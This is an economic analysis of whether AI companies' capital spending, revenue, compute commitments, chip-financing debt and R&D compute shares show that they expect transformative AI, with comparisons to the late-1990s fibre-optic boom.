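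The spending data show only how much capital companies want, so they don't establish that companies will start behaving this way in 2028 and were not already doing so in 2024. Many combinations of a completed jump and a possible one lead to the same amount of capital. Each row below gives a combination that would justify the same 2.69-fold rise.

| Jump already completed | Chance next year of a further 2.69-fold jump | *Or* chance next year of a further 20-fold jump |
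|---|---|---|
| 2.69-fold | 0% | 0% |
| 2-fold | 23% | 3% |
| 1.5-fold | 51% | 7% |
| None | 100% | 15% |

A company that has seen no productivity gain but expects a 20-fold jump with 15% probability would buy as much as one whose productivity has already risen 2.69-fold. Wachter and Wachter call their assumption that nobody in 2025 anticipates the better odds of 2028 "admittedly unrealistic", and say that anticipation would somewhat lower their estimate of the first jump. The bottom row shows that anticipation could remove the first jump altogether.

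The table shows only the chance of a jump next year because, in the simple model, companies can adjust their capital every year. Real data centres take longer to build, so the chance of a jump two or three years away matters too.

Output can distinguish the two explanations better than capital can. After a completed 2.69-fold jump, output rises by 93% immediately with the old equipment, and reaches 2.69 times its former level once the new equipment is running. If companies buy that equipment only because a jump might come, output rises by 39%. The last dollar of equipment then earns about 21 cents a year, less than the 25 cents it loses in value. Companies accept this loss because the same dollar would earn about $1.52 a year after a 20-fold jump.

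If revenue keeps up with capital, a completed jump is the likelier explanation, whereas capital that stays far ahead of revenue suggests anticipation, a race or a mistake. A gap of a year or two is weak evidence, because data centres earn nothing until they are finished, whatever the reason for building them. End users' spending on AI is a better test than a hyperscaler's sales, which may reflect AI developers' anticipation.

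Wachter and Wachter write that the boom is "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data". This fits poorly with their reading, because by their equations a completed jump should immediately have raised the AI sector's output by an amount worth nearly 3% of GDP. Statisticians may be slow to measure this increase, but its absence is what we would expect if much of the spending were anticipatory.

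### Bubbles and races

Wachter and Wachter say that their method measures the productivity gain managers *believe* in. If managers are too optimistic, the model's GDP forecasts will be wrong, but that matters less if the goal is only to learn what managers expected.

Races are a bigger problem, because they can raise spending even when nobody's expectations of AI have changed. Wachter and Wachter take their point about winner-take-all markets from a 1980 paper on research races by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz.

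The company-by-company results partly answer this objection. Even if each hyperscaler plans as though it will be the only survivor, each still needs its productivity to at least double. But this calculation counts anything that lets a company's equipment earn more as productivity, whether that is better AI or customers taken from rivals. Suppose five companies share a market equally, and AI does not enlarge it. If each expects to end up with half the market, each will want 2.5 times its present equipment. The formula would then give a 2.5-fold productivity jump for all five, although their expected shares add up to 250% of the market.

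Companies can also spend heavily in a race without misjudging their chances. If a market were worth $100 billion to whoever won it, and each company's chance of winning equaled its share of total spending, two companies would each do best by spending $25 billion, for a total of $50 billion. Increasing the number of companies to five would lower the best amount for each to $16 billion but raise total spending to $80 billion.

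*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on the same theory to study how fast AI developers advance. It separates the contest between developers from two other influences on racing: how heavily a developer discounts the future and how far it ignores the risks its speed creates for others. The paper also cites a 2026 result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, a change that spending totals would not show.

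### Do the hyperscalers have to believe in AGI?

Cahn's 2025 claim that only AGI could justify the spending referred more to companies' plans than to purchases they had already made. Companies were talking about building 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres when ChatGPT's annualised revenue was a little over $12 billion and Anthropic's was more than $5 billion. Cahn treated Microsoft and Amazon as partial exceptions because they seemed more interested in getting customers to use existing models, but described Oracle, Meta and the data-centre company CoreWeave as "going all in". Wachter and Wachter's results only partly fit this division. Oracle needs the largest productivity gain and Amazon the smallest, but Microsoft needs a larger one than Meta.

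Whether Cahn's conclusion follows depends heavily on what a gigawatt costs. At Wachter and Wachter's $12.5 billion per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would cost $1.25 trillion and, using their 40% user cost, would have to earn $500 billion in the first year. At Epoch AI's $38 billion, the same capacity would have to earn $1.5 trillion, and 250 gigawatts would have to earn $3.8 trillion. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year in total. It is hard to see how AI could earn $3.8 trillion a year without doing a large part of the world's work, but earning $500 billion would require much less. Companies can also talk about 250 gigawatts without committing any money, and they can drop plans they have not paid for.

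In July 2026 the LessWrong essay made a similar argument about all five hyperscalers, using money they had spent or committed. It takes the $1.67 trillion of capital from Wachter and Wachter's model and multiplies it by the user cost:

(0.15 + 0.25) × $1.67 trillion ≈ $667 billion a year.

The hardware has to earn this after running costs, so the required revenue is higher. For comparison, AWS's sales were running at $184 billion a year in the autumn. But the $1.67 trillion is still based on the assumption that companies bought nearly all the extra equipment at the start. The table below instead tracks purchases year by year, using different rates of depreciation and required return.

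| Depreciation | Required return | Value of 2024–27 purchases at the end of 2027 | Must earn in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | $1.97 trillion | $786 billion |
| 25% | 8% | $1.97 trillion | $649 billion |
| 15% | 15% | $2.15 trillion | $644 billion |
| 15% | 8% | $2.15 trillion | $494 billion |

On the essay's own assumptions, the requirement is $786 billion, which includes Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI. Subtracting the 2022 spending level of $155 billion from every year lowers the requirement to $617 billion. The essay's figure of $667 billion lies between these two and is reasonable, although the essay reached it by a questionable method.

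The next step is weaker. The essay assumes that hyperscalers will keep a third of what their customers save on salaries. It estimates that AI could help with work that accounts for 59% of American pay, or about $8.5 trillion a year. For hyperscalers to collect $667 billion, AI would have to save their customers 24% of that amount, or about 14% of all American pay. If that happened within four years, as the essay expects, it would add more than three percentage points a year to growth, which would be a large step towards transformative AI.

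But the hyperscalers sell to the whole world. If AI could help with the same 59% of the world's $50 trillion in pay, it would need to save only 7% of those salaries, or 4% of all pay. Spread over four years, that is about one percentage point a year. The real requirement is probably between the American and worldwide figures, because AI saves less money in poorer countries, where wages are lower but chips cost the same. Some of the income will come from advertising and entertainment, which need not replace anyone's work. However, a third is a generous share for hyperscalers to keep. If they kept a tenth, the required savings would be 79% of the American salaries or 23% of the worldwide ones.

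The essay also argues that there is no comfortable middle outcome, because competition will eliminate profits unless AGI arrives and the leading developers stay ahead. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best models and sell for about a twentieth of the price. This argument is stronger for developers than for hyperscalers, since someone running a cheap open-weight model still needs chips and may well rent them from Amazon or Microsoft. Low prices hurt the hyperscalers mainly if developers can no longer pay for the capacity they have ordered.

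Executives could justify the $667 billion without believing in AGI, but they would have to expect AI to have a much larger effect than the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted in 2024, when he estimated that it would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. The spending is good evidence that they expect AI to be a very large business, but much weaker evidence that they expect it to transform the economy.

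The evidence from spending may also not be independent of other forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) regards capital investment as a useful input to AGI forecasts because informed people are risking their own money. But it also says that forecasts extrapolating from growth in computing power increasingly shape investment. If such a forecast persuades an executive to build a data centre, a forecaster who then cites the data centre as confirmation is counting the forecast twice.

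### Why confident investors would spend more

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation and the economy affect each other, leads to the opposite inference. In GATE, investment goes into chips, data centres and research. More computing power and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of the tasks people now do, which raises output and funds more investment. A single imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to invest to maximise the value of consumption over time.

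By default, the model starts with world output of $110 trillion a year and discounts future consumption at 5% a year. AI can eventually do every task, given enough computing power, and the planner knows in advance how much computing power each task will need. The model does include bottlenecks. Tasks depend on each other, so even unlimited AI labour on a third of them would raise the output of all labour combined by only 87%. Expanding the stock of chips quickly also costs extra.

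Even so, the planner invests heavily before AI has produced much. When Epoch AI announced GATE in March 2025, it reported that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Potlogea and Ho later put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The hyperscalers' guidance for 2026 is less than 1% of world output. Investors apparently either do not share GATE's assumptions or cannot act on them, since otherwise they would be spending far more.

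Potlogea and Ho tested two possible reasons for the gap. The first is that developers cannot keep all the benefits of their research, because others copy it. Making the planner undervalue research tenfold barely changed first-year investment. The second is doubt about the technology, which they then added as a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. Together the two changes cut investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still over $16 trillion.

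Investors need not be even more doubtful than that, because GATE's planner counts every benefit to everyone, while a company counts only what it can charge for. Bringing full automation forward by a year might be worth up to $50 trillion to the world, but a company that could charge for 1% of that would collect up to $500 billion. The research adjustment does not fix this, because it lowers only the value the planner places on research and still counts the full benefit of running the chips. GATE also has no competing companies, prices or interest rates, and Epoch AI lists their absence as a significant limitation.

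Epoch AI says that GATE's results are conditional on its assumptions and are not its own forecasts, and that the quantitative predictions are much less reliable than the general patterns. With the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They say they cannot fully explain the gap between the model and actual investment, but their possible reasons include future regulation and taxes, the cost of automating physical work, and a human tendency to assume that things will continue as normal. They still take the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI.

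Wachter and Wachter likewise think their estimate may understate what managers expect, because firms may invest less than their expectations would justify. Managers may dislike risk, stick too closely to what they did last year, or prefer a quiet life, and companies with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high. Some AI leaders talk as though they expect much more. Wachter and Wachter convert Amodei's "country of geniuses" into 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year, for a total of $52 trillion. That is about 22 times their estimate of the AI sector's output after 2027. Reaching that level would take roughly three further jumps, one more than in their singularity scenario.

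Their formula gives a rough estimate of how much capital a company would want if it expected a jump like this. A company that saw an even chance of a 20-fold jump next year would want 8.6 times its 2022 capital, before counting any gains so far. The hyperscalers are on course for about 3.5 times their 2022 capital by the end of 2027. If none of the jump has happened yet, that would match a 20% chance. Any gains so far would lower the implied chance. It would be higher if companies are cautious, or if shortages of chips or power leave them with less capital than they want.

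## Revenue, contracts and lending

Revenue is the most direct check on whether demand has caught up with spending on data centres. The hyperscalers' sales partly reflect what developers expect, so the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic collect from their own customers is a more useful measure.

### Revenue earned and run rates

Fast-growing companies often quote an annualised run rate, which scales up sales from a few recent weeks to a full year. Revenue earned is what the company sold in a given quarter or year. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had a run rate of $9 billion, according to the investment firm InterCapital, but Peck reports that it earned $4.6 billion during the year. Both figures can be right, because most of the year's sales came in its last months.

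Anthropic calculates its run-rate revenue by annualising 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The resulting $81 billion is well above the $33.2 billion the company earned in the first nine months of 2026.

| $ billions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue earned in 2025 | 4.6 | 13.1 |
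| Revenue earned, July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 10 |
| Operating loss, July–September 2026 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| Latest run rate | 81 (end of October) | about 50 (end of November) |
| Spending commitments | 900.9, mostly by 2045 | about 600, by 2030 |

OpenAI's revenue and loss for the third quarter imply costs of about $21 billion, or $2.10 for every dollar of sales. The revenue figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and the loss from GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI spent $34 billion, or $2.60 per dollar of sales, according to audited accounts first reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (2026).

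Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that most of it was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. Since that charge reveals little about how the business performed, the operating loss is a better measure.

### Whether capacity leads or follows

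Anthropic's computing capacity seems to have lagged behind demand for most of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* described paying customers running into usage limits and outages.

In the third quarter, by contrast, Anthropic's computing bill rose 77% to $9.9 billion while revenue rose 47%, so revenue per dollar of computing fell to $1.72 (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). About half of the bill was for short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than capacity it books years ahead. A company is unlikely to pay that premium unless it has reserved too little capacity, so even this quarter looks more like catching up with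 demand than building ahead of it.

A shortage shows only that demand exceeds supply at the current price. When Anthropic capped usage at busy times, OpenAI said it would double its limits. OpenAI may have had spare capacity or been willing to lose money to win customers. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A developer can also create its own shortage by using computers for research when they could have served customers.

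Anthropic's long-term commitments look much more like building ahead. By November 10 it had agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. In June its customers had contracted for only $10.8 billion of future services, and most can cut their usage or leave at short notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has therefore committed about $83 for every $1 its customers had signed for. But the mismatch does not show that Anthropic is counting on transformative AI, because a supermarket also signs a long lease without any promise from its shoppers.

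The payment dates are more informative than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026 and expects $451.6 billion to fall due by the end of 2030. About $449 billion remains after that, nearly all of it due from 2031 to 2045. Spread evenly over those fifteen years, that is about $30 billion a year, less than Anthropic already spends on computing.

The commitments are heaviest from 2028 to 2030. About $381 billion falls between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year. If computing keeps taking 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic will need revenue averaging about $200 billion a year over that period. That is 2.5 times its October run rate and would require growth of a little over 40% a year. AWS, with more than twice the sales, has just grown 39%. Anthropic can therefore meet these commitments without transformative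 AI if it sustains growth close to AWS's current rate.

This calculation excludes contracts Anthropic has yet to sign and $150–175 billion of likely payments that have no fixed amount. But some of the commitments are not firm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the slightly lower total at the time was subject to termination rights or unmet conditions.

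Anthropic's shareholders appear to expect more revenue than the contracts require. PitchBook (2026) calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. In November the company sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

### The loan for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies buy the equipment, and they can borrow money to do so because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

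Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan Anthropic announced in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. The largest part is $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Lenders led by funds that Apollo manages are providing it in about sixteen stages as the chips arrive. A company set up just for this deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who have a claim on the chips if Anthropic stops paying.

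The debt has three parts, called tranches. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, supports $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it must then cover what those lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
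| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

If the lease repays the whole debt over five years at an average interest rate of about 6%, Anthropic will pay roughly $8 billion a year. That is nearly all of its annualised revenue when it announced the plan, but about a sixth of its annualised revenue by May 2026, which had passed $47 billion.

Lenders in the two A tranches mainly need to believe that Broadcom can pay. Lenders in the B tranche need to believe that Anthropic will keep paying for five years, or that the chips will still be worth enough to repay them if it doesn't. The interest rates give a rough idea of how confident B lenders must be. Suppose a lender treats the A2 tranche as safe and wants the same average return from B. For every $100 lent for a year, B promises $108.50 and must return $105.75 on average. If a default would cost the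 lender everything, B is worth buying only if the chance of default is below 2.5% a year, or about 12% over five years. If the lender would recover half, the limit is about 5% a year, or 23% over five years.

A lender who also wants to be paid for taking a risk must think default is less likely than that. But no lender needs to expect transformative AI to make the loan, and a lender who did expect it would still earn only 8.5%.

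These limits are rough because the 2.75-point gap between the rates reflects more than default risk. The A2 lenders have Broadcom's support and are also repaid first. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while it owed the full $34.5 billion, and the chips sold for $32 billion. The A lenders would get all $30 billion they were owed without Broadcom's help, while the B lenders would get $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. The B lenders would therefore want a higher rate even if Broadcom had promised nothing. If the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay the A lenders the missing $10 billion and the B lenders would get nothing. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth to lenders. Part of the gap may also compensate lenders for holding debt that is hard to sell.

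Another loan behind the same plan shows that other factors can also affect the rate. TeraWulf, a data-centre developer, borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% to build a site called Lake Mariner. It will rent the site to Fluidstack, a company that supplies computing capacity to Anthropic. Google will cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying, yet the rate is closer to that of the unsupported chip debt than to the 5.75% on the supported debt. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are worried about construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

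### Foresight, anticipation or luck

Anthropic had annualised revenue of less than $9 billion when it announced the buildout and more than $47 billion six months later. Epoch AI says that much of the financing was arranged in early 2026, before revenue rose sharply, and takes this as evidence that investors will lend against an AI company's future growth. Some lenders probably had more evidence of that growth than Anthropic's planners had in November, because annualised revenue had, according to InterCapital, already reached $30 billion early in the second quarter.

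Expecting strong demand would be enough to explain the plan. Anthropic's run rate had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Someone who expected tenfold annual growth to continue would have forecast about $23 billion for the end of May 2026 and $61 billion for the end of October. Even that forecast would have been too low, and the chip lease required much less growth. If the run rate had only doubled, to $18 billion, the lease would have taken about 45% of it. That would have been uncomfortable but perhaps manageable for a company with plenty of investors' money.

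In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic bases its purchases of computing power on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If it does, it should expect to run short of capacity about nine times in ten, so the shortage in April doesn't show that it forecast badly.

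Anthropic's leaders take transformative AI seriously. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company warned investors it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. That expectation may have made its leaders more willing to sign compute contracts. But Amodei says he limits purchases because he is unsure about revenue, and a purchase that makes sense even if growth is low would also make sense to someone who expected no transformation.

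Luck probably explains why revenue grew so much more than the plan needed. The borrowing might also look much less far-sighted if Epoch AI had chosen OpenAI for its case study instead of Anthropic, the developer whose sales rose sharply. OpenAI has made similar commitments, but its run rate did not grow in October or November. Its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

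OpenAI's next decisions about computing power could be more informative than Anthropic's success. A company expecting ordinary growth should order less computing power after disappointing sales. If OpenAI orders more without a new commercial reason, that would suggest it is anticipating transformative AI or responding to rivals. Keeping its existing orders would be weaker evidence, because it may be unable to reduce them.

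### Linked customers and order backlogs

Broadcom's promise is a form of vendor financing, in which a supplier helps its customer pay for the supplier's own products. The supplier may lend the money, guarantee someone else's loan or buy shares in the customer. This is common in ordinary business and can accompany real demand, as when carmakers lend to people who want their cars. The supplier's risk is that a struggling customer will stop ordering and repaying at the same time.

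Amazon finances the two developers that have placed its largest known AI orders. In April 2026 it agreed to buy up to $25 billion more of Anthropic's shares, according to InterCapital, and Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS over ten years. Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which promised to buy another $100 billion of AWS services. If Amazon pays these sums in full, they could cover about a third of the two developers' orders.

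Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, has a similar relationship with it. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026). That was $4 billion more than OpenAI's revenue, so investors must have funded at least $4 billion of Microsoft's sales to OpenAI. Microsoft and SoftBank, another large shareholder, also paid OpenAI almost $1.2 billion together. If all of that was for OpenAI's services, it made up 9% of OpenAI's revenue.

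These links affect how to interpret the hyperscalers' order backlogs, the value of services customers have ordered but not yet received. AWS had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026, or about three years of sales at its current rate. Anthropic's minimum equals 19% of this, and adding OpenAI's brings the share to about 36%. Their combined share is slightly lower if AWS has already delivered some of what they ordered. Without them, AWS would still have about two years of sales on order, so a large part of its demand comes from other customers.

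Other hyperscalers depend more on a single developer. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of a $625 billion backlog. Oracle's backlog was $523 billion in late 2025, and news reports put its contract with OpenAI at about $300 billion.

Adding up backlogs can also count the same demand more than once. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf can count the rent Fluidstack has promised, and Fluidstack can count the payments Anthropic has promised, but only Anthropic will use the computers. Even separate orders can depend on the same forecast. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion. If its sales forecast is wrong, all three companies may have trouble collecting.

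### Spending more than comes in

Operating cash flow is the money a company brings in after running costs, before it buys equipment. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to pay for part of what they build.

That makes the investment riskier, but it doesn't show why a company made it. Amazon's capital expenditure also exceeded its operating cash flow in 2021 and 2022, when it was building warehouses for shoppers who had moved online during the pandemic. Amazon had overestimated ordinary demand, and it cut its spending in 2023.

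Peck describes an analysis by the economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, who found that hyperscalers' spending has exceeded their AI revenue by nearly $1 trillion since 2024. They count SpaceX as a sixth hyperscaler. By Peck's account, AI revenue would have to triple or quadruple in 2027 and every year after that for a decade. Tripling every year for ten years would multiply revenue by about 59,000, so the economists presumably mean that revenue must rise to three or four times its present level and stay there.

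A gap of this kind can appear even when every investment is on course to earn its full required return. Suppose a company spends $100 million on chips in the first year, $200 million in the second and $400 million in the third. If the chips lose 25% of their value each year and earn exactly the 40% user cost, they will earn about $393 million over the three years. That is $307 million less than the company will have spent, a gap equal to 44% of its total spending. Construction delays would make the gap larger.

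The hyperscalers' gap is a much larger share of their spending than 44%, so delays would have to explain a lot of it. Goldman Sachs also found that AI revenue was below what hyperscalers needed to break even, but was more optimistic that the investments would eventually pay off. Anthropic and OpenAI together sold about $27 billion of services in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that rate. That is about a sixth of the $667 billion a year that the LessWrong essay estimates the hyperscalers' equipment must earn, although the equipment also earns money from advertising and other cloud customers. Revenue is still well behind investment, though very fast ordinary growth could explain part of the gap.

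### Laboratories with nothing to sell

Current sales can't explain investment in a company that has none. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, said at its launch that its only product would be a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a $32 billion valuation. It had nothing on sale and at most a few dozen employees.

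Unlike the chip lenders, these investors bought shares and would gain from an unlikely success, so they can reasonably pay a high price for a company that will probably fail. OpenAI was worth about $300 billion in the spring of 2025. Ignoring the delay before any payoff, an 11% chance of matching that value would have justified valuing Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion. A 2% chance of matching Anthropic's November 2026 valuation would also have been enough. An investor could accept either estimate while expecting the company to sell something much less dramatic than superintelligence.

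Investors may also have been paying for the people. In 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its staff. Google made a similar deal worth about $2.7 billion with Character.AI. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and, after Sutskever refused, hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

The possibility of a sale limits what investors can lose. Start-up investors are usually entitled to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything. If that applied here, a sale for $3 billion would repay all the investors, even though it would be less than a tenth of the company's valuation. But Gross's departure shows that talent is weak security, because a rival can hire the people without buying the company.

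Some laboratories have no product only because they haven't launched one yet. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, raised $2 billion in July 2025 and released a tool for customising AI models three months later.

Funding for Safe Superintelligence is better evidence of anticipation than a new Amazon data centre, because the company's stated plan depends on AI far beyond what anyone sells today. But the $3 billion it had raised by April 2025 was less than 1% of the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure that year. That funding shows that a few venture investors were willing to back the plan, but it is very weak evidence of why the hyperscalers are building.

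### The fibre-optic boom

In the late 1990s American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre for the internet. Many relied on a claim, which WorldCom executives helped to spread, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996 but was now doubling only about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the faster rate and eightfold at the slower one. The companies had assumed that a real but brief burst of growth would continue, and anyone extrapolating from Anthropic's tenfold annual revenue growth could make the same mistake.

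By 2002, common estimates put the share of fibre in use at less than 5%. Most of the cost of laying fibre is in digging the trench, so it makes sense to add spare strands while the trench is open, and low use alone did not prove that the companies had built too much. Falling prices and failing companies were clearer evidence. The price of sending data over long distances had collapsed, partly because new equipment let each strand carry far more. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July. New investors later paid $250 million for most of Global Crossing, which had listed more than $20 billion of assets.

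Loans and sales between companies had hidden the problem for a while. The equipment maker Lucent lent money to its telecoms customers, including Winstar, which went bankrupt in 2001. Global Crossing and Qwest sold each other network capacity and recorded the sales as revenue, so each appeared to have a customer.

Investors who bet on the internet were right about its importance, but many lost money because they paid too much or were too early. In an essay on AI and bubbles, the decision-making researchers Benartzi and Puntoni point out that Amazon's shares fell 94% between late 1999 and late 2001 and took nearly ten years to recover. They also show how much less a company is worth when its returns are later, smaller and riskier. If it will produce $100 of value in five years and investors discount that at 10% a year, it is worth $62 today. If it takes ten years to produce $50, and investors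 want 20% a year because of the greater risk, it is worth only $8. Shareholders in the bankrupt fibre companies did even worse, because the networks had new owners by the time they proved useful.

An AI glut would probably leave less behind than the fibre glut did, because unused fibre still works after ten years, while AI chips lose most of their value in that time. The signs would be similar, though, with idle computers, falling rents and developers that stop paying. Rents would probably change first. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was still paying extra for computing power at short notice, whereas in a glut short-term capacity should be the cheapest kind.

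## How AI developers divide their computing power and money

A developer can use the same chips to serve customers or to do research. Experiments earn nothing until the research leads to something the company can sell. Unlike total spending, the split between R&D compute and inference therefore shows how much present income a developer gives up for future models.

But a high research share can also reflect weak sales, because computing power that customers don't use goes to research. The split is most informative when computing power is scarce, because the company then gives up sales to do research.

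### Estimating the split

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was then selling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the total for the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 1.25 and 2.19 million. Some of the uncertainty comes from not knowing whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion is close, at 1.64 million, but the two methods differ by about a third for 2024.

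Anthropic's total is less reliable. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip.

Dividing the total between research and inference requires financial figures, which for the American companies come mostly from press reports.

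| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $2 billion | 71% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Information reported that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, and Epoch AI takes this as the cost of R&D compute. The same article gave a gross margin of 40%, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Epoch AI counts the other 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue, or $2.7 billion, as spending on inference. It calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative" because they come from projections made in December 2025 and nobody outside the company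 knew exactly what the accounts included.

Anthropic's securities filing allows a rough check on the total. The company spent $2.3 billion on computing in the first half of 2025, and Tully's figures imply at least $2.9 billion in the last quarter. If third-quarter spending fell between that of the second and fourth quarters, Anthropic spent roughly $7–8 billion over the year, a little more than the $6.8 billion in the table.

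The OpenAI and Anthropic rows are not quite comparable. Microsoft and other cloud companies run both developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI counts that computing power for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which did not pay for it. Including it could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total, all of it for inference, which would lower OpenAI's 2025 research share from 50% to as little as 40%.

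MiniMax and Z.ai are small Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their figures are the most reliable in the table. They also have the highest research shares, though neither is at the frontier. Z.ai's share is 95% mostly because it had so few customers, with revenue of $27 million in six months. Its higher share therefore doesn't show that it believed in transformative AI more strongly than OpenAI did.

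### The 2026 figures

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. These totals cover both research and inference.

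We can still work out the split at different costs of serving customers (inference). If inference had taken 60 cents of each dollar of revenue, as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, it would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter, which is more than the whole bill. The cost of inference must therefore have fallen relative to revenue. The table below shows the split at three lower costs.

| Inference cost per dollar of revenue | Inference, July–September 2026 | Left for R&D compute | R&D share |
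|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | $2.5 billion | $7.4 billion | 74% |
| 30 cents | $5.1 billion | $4.8 billion | 49% |
| 45 cents | $7.6 billion | $2.3 billion | 23% |

The research share could be almost anything, but research spending has clearly risen. Even in the bottom row, it is about $9 billion a year, more than double the 2025 amount, though some of the increase would come from the high price of short-term contracts.

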